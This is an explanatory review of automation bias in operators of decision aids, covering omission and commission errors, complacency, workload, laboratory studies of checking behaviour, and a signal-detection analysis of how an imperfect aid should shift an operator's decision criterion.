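# Automation bias in operators of decision aids, and how the timing of help matters under high workload

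## Decision aids, operators and the two errors of automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency of people to let a computer's advice, or the absence of it, replace their own search and checking. It arises with decision aids, computer systems that alert, highlight, classify or recommend but leave the decision to a person. Pilots, physicians, plant operators, baggage screeners and security analysts work with such aids, and a good aid usually makes them more accurate. But no aid is always right, and employers keep a person at the screen largely to catch its mistakes. If the aid makes that person worse at catching them, it defeats part of this purpose.

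### Two errors at the X-ray machine

At an airport checkpoint, a screener has a few seconds to check the X-ray image of each cabin bag and either clear the bag or send it for a hand search. On newer machines, software draws a red frame around any area that might contain explosive. Suppose a bag holds a laptop with a bomb inside and the software draws no frame. A screener who glances at the unmarked image and clears the bag makes an omission error, which is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Now suppose the software frames a harmless speakerphone. A screener who stops the bag because of the frame, although the image shows an ordinary, intact device, makes a commission error, which is following wrong advice when contrary evidence was available. Here the commission error delays a passenger by ten minutes, while the omission error may lead to the loss of an aircraft. In a cockpit,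 a commission error can be the more dangerous of the two, for example when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false warning.

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, ran the checkpoint task with 98 professional screeners from one international airport. Every bomb, gun and knife in the test was inside an electronic device. Some screeners worked without an aid and saw the devices in separate trays. Others had the red frames and saw the devices either in trays or in packed bags, where the search is harder. Each aided screener saw 384 images, 16 of which contained bombs. The software framed 12 of the bombs and left four unmarked, and it also framed 34 images that contained no bomb. The aided screeners missed 60% of the unmarked bombs in trays and 82% of those in bags, but followed only 13% and 8% of the false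 alarms, respectively. Huegli and colleagues interpreted the misses as omission errors, but they did not compare them with the unaided group's misses on the same four bombs, which may simply have been hard to see.

The screeners' behavior can also be described in terms of compliance and reliance on silence, which leave open whether it was a mistake. Compliance is acting on an alarm or recommendation. Reliance on silence is taking no action because the aid has raised no alarm. The same person can show little of one and much of the other. The screeners who let most of the unmarked bombs pass also dismissed 42% of the correct alarms in trays and 54% of those in bags, so they complied too little and, if Huegli and colleagues are right, relied on silence too much. Both habits depend on the screener's ability to tell a bomb from a harmless object (sensitivity) and on how much evidence the screener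 requires before stopping a bag (the criterion).

### Cockpits and control rooms

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s, flight computers were taking over more of the crew's work, from plotting fuel-efficient routes to detecting faults. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier, at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, began to study how this affected human judgment. In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka warned that aids introduced to remove human error might create new kinds of it. Mosier and colleagues' definition, quoted in full in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, describes people using an automated cue as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The heuristic, or rule of thumb, is to trust the machine, which is a good rule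 most of the time. But people who rely on it can make two errors: they may follow a wrong suggestion, or fail to act because no suggestion came. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, from May 2026, applies the same two errors to clinicians who take advice from AI systems.

The idea of complacency came from a different setting, in which systems do the work themselves while a person watches for faults. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem in industrial process plants. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can, so the operator has to monitor the automation and do the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Yet experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display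 where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and someone must notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge expected operators to do this badly once the equipment had run acceptably for a long time. She also found it ironic to ask a person to check, in real time, a computer that was installed because it did the job better than the person. She based her argument on practice and earlier studies and ran no new experiment. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* examined case studies from three fields and found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

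Complacency, in the sense that researchers can test, means monitoring an automated system less than its actual error rate and the stakes justify. Operators cannot watch everything, so it is sensible to look less often at a source that seldom fails. In the baggage test, an aided screener saw 338 images without a frame, four of which contained a bomb. The absence of a frame correctly indicated that there was no bomb nearly 99% of the time, and Huegli and colleagues thought that relying on it seemed rational. The screeners still had to search every image for guns and knives, which the software never marked, and the aid did not impair their detection of either. A missed bomb is therefore poor evidence of complacency unless there is also evidence that the operator looked less carefully than the odds and consequences of a miss justified.

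In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley put failures of monitoring and biased decisions under the single heading of misuse, by which they meant over-reliance on automation. Over-reliance, the most general of these terms, means accepting an aid's output or silence with less checking than its accuracy warrants. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, and that both problems occur in experts as well as beginners. They concluded that the two overlap and proposed a joint model centered on attention.

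Omission errors show how little separates monitoring software too little from relying on it too much. A screener who does not examine a bag because the software left it unmarked has monitored the software too little and has also treated the lack of a mark as a substitute for a search, so either description fits. Commission errors fit both descriptions less neatly. An operator can look at a gauge, see that it contradicts the computer and still follow the computer, apparently without having missed anything.

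### Workload and situation awareness

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited attention and memory that the current tasks take up. It differs from the demands of the task. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave some novice screeners ten seconds for each image and others five. This changed the demand, but how much of each screener's capacity the shorter limit used up would depend on their skill, fatigue and effort.

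The simplest way to measure workload is to ask operators to rate it. Scales such as the NASA Task Load Index have them score mental demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and similar factors after a task. A secondary task measures workload indirectly. The operator responds to tones or does sums alongside the main job, and worse answers indicate that the main job leaves less spare capacity. Physiological signals such as heart rate, pupil size and the brain's electrical activity can be recorded continuously without interrupting the operator, but they also respond to light, movement and emotion.

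Workload ratings need particular care where an aid is involved, because a lower rating may mean either that the aid has relieved the operator or that the operator has stopped checking and left the thinking to the aid. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, from September 2026, describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they rated their mental burden lower and their confidence higher, even in cases where a correct answer changed to an incorrect one.

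Situation awareness is knowing what is happening in the monitored scene, what it means and what comes next. A common test is to freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screen and ask the operator about the scene. Bainbridge noted that operators who control a plant by hand may come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. In that time they build up a set of predictions and decisions about the process, which is more useful than the raw readings. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system lacks these and must act on minimal information. An aid that takes over monitoring can therefore reduce the operator's workload, but it may also reduce their situation awareness.

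### Three meanings of timing

If constant help weakens checking, better-timed help is an obvious remedy to try. However, "timing" has three meanings in this literature, and a result about one cannot be assumed to hold for the others.

The timing of help can refer to whether the aid is on at a given moment. An always-on aid, which many papers call static automation, supports the operator regardless of workload or performance. An adaptive aid switches on or off automatically in response to events, the operator's performance or the operator's state, for instance when a physiological signal suggests high workload. An adaptable aid is one the operator turns on or off.

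Timing can also refer to how early an alert comes within an event. The useful measure is lead time, the time between an alert and the last moment when action still helps. Ten seconds of lead time may be enough for an operator with nothing else to do but too little for one in the middle of another task.

Timing can also refer to whether advice comes before or after the operator's own judgment. In Rieger and colleagues' luggage test, a green or red disc appeared two seconds before the X-ray image, so the novices knew what the aid recommended before they had seen the bag. The same aid could have shown its recommendation only after they had searched the image and given an answer. An adaptive aid that comes on only under high workload might still warn too late or show its advice before the operator has looked.

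### What an experiment needs

Automation bias can be detected only when the aid errs. When the aid is right, a person who checks everything and a person who checks nothing tend to give the same answers, so counting how often people agree with it cannot reveal the bias. Experimenters therefore have to make the aid miss some problems and sometimes give false advice, while keeping the correct evidence in view. They also need an unaided group that faces the same events, because people miss things without an aid too.

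Skitka's report describes one such experiment, in which 80 undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an always-on monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended the response. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map never did. Out of 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong directive on another six.

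The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while the unaided students missed 0.18 (3%). Both groups faced the same six events, so difficulty cannot explain the gap. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group 65% correct on these events, but her reported mean implies 59%.) The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong directives, even though the gauge or map that contradicted each one was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. There is no comparable figure for the unaided students because they had no directives to follow.

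The aided students still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. On the 88 events where the aid was right, they gave about 11 more correct responses than the unaided students. They gave a little over two fewer on the unannounced events and about four fewer on the wrong directives, which leaves a net gain of five. Judging the aid requires both measurements, because overall performance improved while detection of the aid's errors got worse. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports a similar pattern in medicine. Participants missed prescribing errors when the software gave no alert and acted on alerts that were clinically wrong, but made far fewer errors when the alerts were right.

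On average, Skitka's students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so blind faith does not describe them well. The aid also did not make their work measurably easier. They rated the task just as difficult and effortful as the unaided group did, and their joystick tracking was no better.

These were students in a short session, with an aid that failed on 12 events in 100, far more often than would be acceptable in an airliner. But an aid that failed as rarely as a good one in service would give researchers almost no errors to count. Rieger and colleagues had 45 novices screen luggage with and without an aid, and the novices did worse overall with it. The aid was right 85% of the time, and nearly all its mistakes were false alarms. It missed a weapon only once in every block of 60 images, so each participant had just two chances to make an omission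 error. Making an aid fail more often would produce enough errors to count, but it would also give people a reason to watch it more closely than they would at work.

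## Why operators check an always-on aid less

Operators learn how far to trust an aid mostly by working with it, and an aid that is always on and nearly always right gives them little reason to doubt it. For example, a control-room operator in a chemical plant might have an aid that names the likely cause of each alarm. In her first week she opens the pressure and flow readings behind every diagnosis, and her trust rises as they confirm each one. The shift log, the telephone and the maintenance permits also need her attention, and the time she spends confirming correct diagnoses is the easiest to give up. She begins to open two readings where she used to open five, or she opens all five and barely takes them in. One day the aid misdiagnoses a leak as a stuck valve, and she orders the wrong repair. Often little harm follows, because a backup system holds the pressure or someone on the next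 shift finds the leak and never tells her. She then assumes the aid was right again and is a little less likely to check the next diagnosis.

Operators can come to check an aid less without ever deciding to. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, by Parasuraman and Manzey, explains this drift with a model of attention. The model starts with complacency potential, a person's readiness to attend less closely to an automated system. That readiness depends on the person, such as their attitude to technology, and on the system, such as its reliability and consistency. Whether it affects behavior depends on the situation, especially on how many other tasks need attention. If it does, the operator takes in less of the raw information, either by not looking at it or by looking without processing it. This reduces situation awareness at once, but it harms performance only when the aid is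 wrong. Each uneventful case increases complacency potential, and a failure that the operator notices reduces it.

Experiments can test this model by checking whether people who follow wrong advice noticed the evidence against it. They should mostly have missed it if attention is the cause, but should have seen it and overruled it if the rival explanation is right and they believe the computer over the gauge.

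Skitka's flight simulation reproduced, on a small scale, the last step in operators' drift toward checking less. A gauge that went into the red returned to a safe reading after ten seconds if nobody pressed the button, so a student who missed it saw no consequence. Skitka counted any reaction as noticing, even a press of the wrong button, so when aided students missed an event that the aid had not announced, they had not reacted at all. General inattention would have affected the unaided students too, but they missed hardly any of these events, so Skitka attributed the omissions to the aid.

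### An aid whose reliability never changes

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) were the first to measure how complacency affects performance, in two experiments with 40 people in all. In one experiment, participants kept a marker on target with a joystick, managed the fuel in a set of tanks and supervised an automated system that dealt with engine malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunction the automation missed. For some participants, the automation handled the same share of malfunctions throughout, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes, so average reliability was the same in the constant and variable conditions.

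The groups' detection rates diverged after about 20 minutes. Participants detected about 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and about 82% when it varied. These figures don't measure overall performance, but they suggest that people can become less watchful even when an aid is not very reliable. Even the more reliable of the constant versions missed one malfunction in eight, but because its failure rate never changed, nothing in the session prompted participants to reassess it.

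In the other experiment, monitoring was the only task. Participants detected the failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and believing that the automation usually works did not stop people from checking it when they had no other task. This fits the attention model, but it does not settle whether complacency requires high workload.

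### What people check and what they skip

A missed failure does not show how the operator was working, so Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded what operators checked. They had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, in which nine kinds of fault could occur. Each tank level, flow reading and history graph stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, and then appeared for only ten seconds. The computer log therefore recorded exactly what each student had opened before ordering a repair. The students also had to enter the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

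Fourteen students worked without an aid throughout, and three other groups of 14 each used a different aid. One aid diagnosed each fault, another also listed the actions to take, and the most automated carried out those actions once the student had confirmed the diagnosis. All the students had practiced for hours and passed a test on the faults. Manzey and colleagues told the aided students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses over three 40-minute blocks.

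The aided students performed better overall, though those with the most automated aid lost some manual skill. Their first repair order was right almost every time, compared with about 91% of the time for the unaided group, and they found faults faster. Their checking declined less than one would expect from the story of the plant operator. They gradually opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, but still opened about 93.5% of those they needed to confirm a diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues regarded this as efficient because the students had learned which readings mattered.

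The students skipped more checks when checking took more work. When two readings were enough to confirm a diagnosis, they completed 97.6% of the necessary checks. This fell to 93.1% when they needed three or four readings, and to 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system and watch how it responded. Students with the most automated aid skipped more of these interventions than the others did, although they usually opened the readings. They also took 20.9 seconds on average to order the correct repair, while the other aided groups took a little over 28 seconds. All three aids gave the same help with diagnosis, so these students were probably faster because they accepted the aid's diagnosis sooner.

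When the aid then gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 aided students (43%) followed it. The share ranged from 36% to 50% across the three aids, with no reliable difference between them. Of the 14 unaided students, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Each student faced only one such fault and the groups were small, but the fault's difficulty can't easily explain the gap between 43% and the unaided group's 7% error rate.

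### Looking without seeing

The two results seem hard to reconcile, since students who opened more than 90% of the essential readings should have caught a wrong diagnosis more often. According to the log, 11 of the 18 who followed the aid had opened every reading they needed to catch the error.

While the aid was right, students who would later follow its wrong diagnosis spent as long on each reading as those who would later reject it. When the aid was wrong, the students who caught the error slowed down sharply, presumably because the readings did not fit the diagnosis, while those who followed the aid kept to their usual pace. They would probably have hesitated if they had noticed the conflict and chosen to believe the aid. Manzey and colleagues concluded that these students had probably looked at the numbers without taking them in, much as people can miss an unexpected object right in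 front of them.

Pace alone cannot establish this, so they ran another experiment with 88 engineering students and the most automated aid. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the simulation stopped and the student answered questions about which readings they had opened and what those readings had shown. Eleven students followed the aid, and six of them had not opened all the readings they needed to check the diagnosis. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had looked at. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, but the reading on their screen had been much lower. Only one of the 11 knew about all the contrary evidence and followed the aid anyway, and he could not clearly explain why. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis,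 only four had comparable gaps in what they could recall.

This favors attention over belief in the computer as the explanation by ten cases to one, although 11 people is a very small sample. The questions also came after the decision, so they tested memory as well as perception. A student could have seen the low flow, accepted the diagnosis a moment later and then remembered the flow that the diagnosis implied. That differs from not seeing the reading, though in both cases the aid's answer has taken the place of the evidence. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2007 simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens that found a similar problem in airline pilots, who looked at the display showing their flight computer's mode and still got the mode wrong.

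If an employer required operators to open every relevant reading and checked the logs, 11 of the 18 students who ordered the wrong repair would still have passed. Eye-tracking has the same weakness, because it records where people look but not what they take in.

### The first failure

The experiment with 88 students also tested how an operator's history with an aid affects the response to its errors. Half the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. In each half, some students then received five correct diagnoses and others 20 before the aid gave a wrong one at the end. The table gives the number in each group who followed that final wrong diagnosis.

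| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 (27%) | 0 of 22 (0%) |
| 20 | 3 of 22 (14%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |

Of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail, 9 followed it, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen it fail early on. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the early failure made 97.4% of the necessary checks, against 92.0% for the others, and the difference lasted through all four half-hour blocks. All 88 had been told beforehand that the aid could be wrong, so seeing it fail had an effect that the warning did not. Staged failures are therefore an obvious idea for training.

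Manzey and colleagues also asked the students how much they trusted the aid. One early failure cut trust sharply, and the ratings took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. The students' checking did not decline again as trust returned. Trust and checking are therefore less closely linked than in the simple account, and an operator who reports high confidence in an aid may still be checking it carefully.

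The table contains a more serious problem for that account. If each success makes people check less, students with 20 correct diagnoses behind them should have been easier to mislead than students with five. Among those who had not seen the aid fail, the students with 20 were misled less often, although the difference is not statistically reliable. The experiment supports a contrast between people who have seen the aid fail and people who have not. The evidence for a gradual decline in checking is weaker, consisting of the rise in trust ratings and the earlier group's neglect of non-essential readings. Two hours may be too short for such a decline to appear. Manzey and colleagues point out that at work these effects develop over months and years.

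The size of the first-failure effect also varies widely. Bahner and colleagues ran two earlier studies in 2008 in which people supervised the same kind of life-support system. In one, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and in the other 75% did. No single laboratory percentage can predict how many operators in a real control room would do the same.

### An experiment in which alertness held up

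Some researchers have looked for a loss of alertness and not found it. Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had 40 students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours in a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students' main job was to spot any two at the same altitude on the same path. To do this, they had to constantly compare the small blocks of figures beside the aircraft. Half the students had an aid that announced such pairs with a message. It missed two of the 24 pairs, one in the first half hour and one near the end.

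The aided students detected 35 of 40 unannounced pairs (87.5%), and the unaided students detected 36 of 40 (90%) of the same pairs. Thackray and Touchstone had expected the aided students to rely on the messages and miss more of these pairs, with the difference growing as the session went on. The aid also never announced a simpler event, in which three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude. Both groups found the Xs equally quickly, and neither slowed down over the two hours. The aided students had evidently kept scanning the screen.

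The aided students were, however, slower to find the first pair that the aid missed. They took 28.2 seconds on average, twice as long as the 14.1 seconds the unaided students needed. For the pair near the end, the times were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, and the difference was no longer reliable. The gap narrowed mainly because the unaided students slowed down, as people usually do after two hours of comparing numbers, while the aided students hardly changed. The first-failure effect may also have contributed, since every aided student had found the first unannounced pair and so had seen the aid fail.

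Such a delay matters less when the problem stays on the screen longer. Thackray and Touchstone left each pair in place for 90 seconds, so a student could take half a minute and still score a detection. Skitka allowed ten seconds for a gauge, and under that limit many of these slow detections would have been misses.

The aid may have done so little harm for other reasons too. The aided students had been told that backing up the automation was an important part of their job, and Thackray and Touchstone thought this had kept them motivated. The students also had no joystick task to draw their eyes away. The Xs appeared in the same blocks of figures that the students compared to find the pairs, so searching for one helped them find the other. The setting was therefore closer to the monitoring-only experiment of Parasuraman and colleagues, where detection was also good, than to their experiment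 with three tasks.

With 40 chances in each group, the study could also have missed a drop of ten percentage points. Thackray and Touchstone concluded only that complacency may not be a significant problem over relatively short periods. They thought only long field studies or highly realistic simulations could show what happens when an aid almost never fails.

### When a check is worth its cost

Checking less may also be the right decision. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that nobody should call an operator complacent without first working out how often an ideal observer with the same things to watch would check them. On this view, many operators described as complacent had divided their attention sensibly, even though the outcome was bad.

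Checking an aid is worthwhile if the expected loss it prevents is greater than the value of the time and attention it takes. The expected loss prevented is the chance that the aid is wrong, multiplied by the chance that the check will catch the error, multiplied by the loss that catching it prevents. Suppose that a check catches 80% of errors, an uncaught error causes a loss of 1,000, and the time and attention for each check are equivalent to a loss of 2. If the aid is wrong once in 200 cases, a check prevents an expected loss of 0.005 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 4, so it is worthwhile. At one error in 1,000 cases, the same check prevents an expected loss of only 0.8 and is no longer worthwhile. The break-even point is one error in 400 cases.

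If the aid makes one error in 1,000 cases, an operator who checked all 1,000 would spend 2,000 to prevent an average loss of 800. She does better to skip the checks, although an error will eventually get through. An investigator who saw only that case might wrongly accuse her of complacency.

The argument explains the experiments less well, because the aids in them failed far more often. The more reliable automation used by Parasuraman and colleagues missed one malfunction in eight. With the invented costs, checking it would be worth 100 each time, but people whose automation had constant reliability missed most of its failures. A defender of rational monitoring could reply that people in a laboratory lose nothing real when they miss a failure, but still have to divide their attention between the automation, the joystick and the fuel tanks. Varying reliability also gives people a good reason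 to look more often, because it shows them that the automation can get worse.

The behavior of the students in Skitka's experiment is harder to defend as rational. They believed that about 18% of the aid's directives were wrong, three times the true figure of 6%, so checking should have seemed more worthwhile to them than it really was. Checking took only a glance at another part of the screen, yet they still followed about two-thirds of the wrong directives. The loss from a mistake was small and the tracking task needed their eyes almost all the time, so their behavior can still count as rational if we assume that a glance away did enough harm to their tracking. But if such assumptions can be adjusted to make any behavior rational, the theory no longer explains much.

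Opening the readings but hardly taking them in is also difficult to justify, because it takes most of the effort of a proper check. If an operator's chance of catching an error falls from 80% to 20%, a check that takes 2 units of effort brings only 1 unit of benefit at an error rate of one in 200. She should either check properly or not check at all. The 11 students who opened every reading and still followed the aid gained nothing from the work, unless they clicked mainly to satisfy the instruction to check.

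The calculation also assumes that the operator knows the aid's error rate, but an operator who has stopped checking has few ways to learn that it has changed. If a software update raises the rate from one error in 1,000 to one in 200, checking becomes worthwhile, but she would need to check to find out. Occasional checks are therefore worth more than their calculated value, because they catch errors and also keep her estimate of the aid's reliability up to date.

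Finally, the operator does the work of checking, but other people often bear the loss when an error gets through. If her own share of the loss is 100 instead of 1,000, and the aid makes one error in 200, a check is worth only 0.4 to her, and skipping it is rational from her point of view. It is still over-reliance by the standard of the job, because the passengers or patients bear the other 900. The fault in that case lies in how her employer has divided the work and the losses, not in a bias of hers.

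### The effort of disagreeing

Disagreeing with an aid can also create work, because someone who rejects its answer may have to supply a better one. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker checked greenhouse gas figures, supposedly extracted by an AI system, against ten tables from company reports. The researchers wrote the figures themselves to control the errors. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the others also had to enter the correct value.

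The extra step led people to accept more of the wrong figures but reject fewer of the correct ones, and overall accuracy did not fall. It was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, a difference that disappeared once the analysis adjusted for age, attitudes to AI, time spent and other characteristics.

Beck and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that people take mental shortcuts to save effort. People may also want stronger evidence before rejecting a figure if rejecting it means more work, whether or not the figure is wrong. We cannot tell from their answers alone whether they examined the tables less carefully, or just as carefully but let more doubts pass. The distinction matters for design because an easier way to report a suspicion would help only the people who have one. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person judge the figures and another correct them.

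The first three figures were all wrong for half the participants and all correct for the rest, but this made no difference to how they judged the remaining seven. That seems to conflict with the lasting effect of an early failure on Manzey's students. In the life-support simulation, however, a red warning light stayed on after a wrong repair, so the failure was hard to overlook. An online worker who accepted a wrong figure went on to the next table without discovering the error, so it could not serve as a warning.

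The other was a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants. It did not improve their work, perhaps because it was too small or because they were already doing their best. Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit but only 31% of those that broke a reporting rule, and a bonus could not help those who did not know the rules. Attitudes toward AI mattered more than the bonus. Among the 1,230 participants who had completed a survey a week earlier, those more favorable to AI accepted more wrong figures, while skeptics were more accurate overall even though they also rejected more correct figures. Nobody did the task without AI suggestions, so the experiment did not measure how many errors the suggestions caused.

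Laboratory studies may still find automation bias partly because participants have no real stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of those nine studies recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and gave them tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four studies that did not find the bias used experts on tasks suited to their work. Where experts did show the bias on realistic tasks, the evidence was much weaker. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. But experts differ from online workers in knowledge as well as motivation. A radiologist may reject a false diagnosis because she cares about the patient or because the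 image looks wrong at a glance, and comparing experts with online workers cannot separate the effect of motivation from that of knowledge.

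## How an alarm or its absence shifts what the operator reports

Even an operator who examines every case carefully should let the aid influence her answer. An alarm from a good aid makes a target more likely, and silence makes one less likely, so she should need less evidence to report a target after an alarm and more after silence. She will then catch fewer of the targets that the aid misses than she would without it, even if she is neither careless nor too trusting. Signal detection theory, a method for analyzing decisions based on noisy evidence, shows how large this effect should be.

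### Evidence and the criterion

Suppose an inspector looks at X-ray images of metal castings, half of which are cracked. Each image gives her an impression of how likely a crack is, which the theory represents as a number. Cracked castings tend to produce higher numbers, but shadows and grain in the images make the numbers for cracked and sound castings overlap. Suppose the numbers average −1 for sound castings and +1 for cracked ones, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages in standard deviations, which here is 2. At a d′ of 0 she would be guessing, and at 5 she would almost never be wrong.

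She also has to decide how high the number must be before she reports a crack, and this is her criterion. If she sets it at 0, she reports 84% of the cracked castings (hits) and 16% of the sound ones (false alarms). Raising it to +1 cuts her false alarms to 2% but her hits to 50%. Lowering it to −1 gives 98% hits and 50% false alarms. She sees equally well in all three cases, so a change in hits alone cannot show whether an operator's sensitivity has changed. Both rates are needed:

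d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The criterion is c, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve. Since z(84%) is about +1 and z(16%) is about −1, the inspector's first pair of rates gives d′ = 2 and c = 0.

The best criterion depends on how common cracks are and what each kind of mistake costs. For any number on her scale, the likelihood ratio is how many times more often cracked castings produce that number than sound ones do. She should report a crack when this ratio is higher than

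β* = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss),

where p is the prevalence, the share of castings that are cracked. On her scale, this puts the best criterion at ln(β*)/d′. If half the castings are cracked and both mistakes cost the same, β* is 1 and the criterion belongs at 0. Rare cracks or expensive false alarms raise it, and expensive misses lower it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the same reasoning to people who check AI-assisted work, where the target is an unsupported statement. It defines over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict.

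### The best use of an imperfect aid

If the inspector also has software that flags 90% of cracked castings and 10% of sound ones, an alarm raises the chance of a crack from 50% to 90%, and silence lowers it to 10%. She should therefore use a different criterion in each case. After an alarm, β* is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, which puts the criterion at ln(1/9)/2 = −1.10. After silence, β* is 9 and the criterion is +1.10. Robinson and Sorkin proposed this model in 1985, and *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to *Leaving money on the table* (2025), gives the formulas for computing the results.

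Among flagged castings, she now reports 98.2% of the cracked ones and 53.9% of the sound ones. Among unflagged castings, she reports 46.1% of the cracked ones and 1.8% of the sound ones. Her overall rates depend on how often the software flags each kind:

hits = 0.9 × 98.2% + 0.1 × 46.1% = 93%

false alarms = 0.1 × 53.9% + 0.9 × 1.8% = 7%

This is much better than the 84% and 16% she managed alone. But she finds only 46% of the cracks that the software misses, whereas she would have found 84% of them without it.

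In a batch of 1,000 castings, the software is wrong about 100: it misses 50 cracks and flags 50 sound castings. An operator who uses the software optimally makes about 38 more mistakes on those 100 castings than without it, half omission errors and half commission errors, but about 127 fewer on the other 900. An experimenter who looked only at the cracks the software missed would see detection fall from 84% to 46% and might diagnose automation bias, even though no other use of the same information would produce fewer mistakes overall. To demonstrate over-reliance, an experimenter has to show that the operator did worse than optimal use of the software would allow.

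The table shows what happens if the inspector moves her criterion too little or too far in response to the software.

| How the inspector uses the software | Hits | False alarms | Cracks found among those the software missed | Mistakes per 1,000 castings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works without it | 84% | 16% | 84% | 159 |
| Moves her criterion half as far as she should | 91% | 9% | 67% | 87 |
| Moves it the right distance | 93% | 7% | 46% | 70 |
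| Moves it twice as far as she should | 91% | 9% | 12% | 89 |
| Copies the software every time | 90% | 10% | 0% | 100 |

An operator who shifts her criterion half as far as she should makes almost the same number of mistakes as one who shifts it twice as far as she should. Overall accuracy therefore cannot show whether an operator relies on an aid too little or too much.

Operators should catch more of an aid's misses when the evidence is clearer. An inspector with a d′ of 4 would find 98% of cracks without the software, and if she adjusts her criterion sensibly when using it, she should still find 93% of the cracks it misses. Skitka's flight simulation was similarly easy without the aid, but students who had the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce. A sensible change of criterion would explain only a small part of those misses. The comparison is rough because the gauges moved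 continuously and did not present separate cases to judge.

The calculation assumes that the operator looks as carefully after silence as after an alarm. If she searches less after silence, her sensitivity falls, and changing her criterion cannot restore it. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, describe an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto whose results suggested such a difference, perhaps because people examined the evidence more carefully after an alert. The calculation also assumes that the cracked castings the software misses are no harder for the inspector to judge than other cracked castings. In practice, the same faint cracks may be hard for both to detect. She would then find fewer of the software's misses even when working alone, so 84% would be the wrong figure to compare her with.

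### When targets are rare

On a real production line, perhaps one casting in 100 is cracked. Out of 10,000 castings, the same software flags 90 of the 100 cracked ones and 990 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only 90 of its 1,080 alarms are right, so a flagged casting has an 8.3% chance of being cracked. Of the 8,920 castings it doesn't flag, 10 are cracked, or about 0.11%. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from breast screening. If 1% of women have cancer and a mammogram detects 80% of cancers but wrongly flags 10% of healthy women, only about 7% of those who test positive have the disease. Many people, including physicians, are surprised by this and mistake the detection rate for the chance that a positive result is right.

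Rare targets also change what the best operator does. If both mistakes are equally bad, the inspector's best criterion without the software is now 2.30, and she would find only 10% of the cracks. With the software, it is 1.20 after an alarm and 3.40 after silence. She would then find 38% of all cracks but less than 1% of those the software missed. This would be unacceptable for aircraft parts, where a miss is far worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, this exactly offsets the rarity of cracks, and she would again find 93% of the cracks and reject 7% of the sound castings. But she would then reject about 690 sound castings to find 93 cracked ones.

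Her two criteria are 2.20 apart in all these cases. Meyer and Kuchar explain that prevalence and costs should move both criteria together, while the gap should depend on how informative the aid is.

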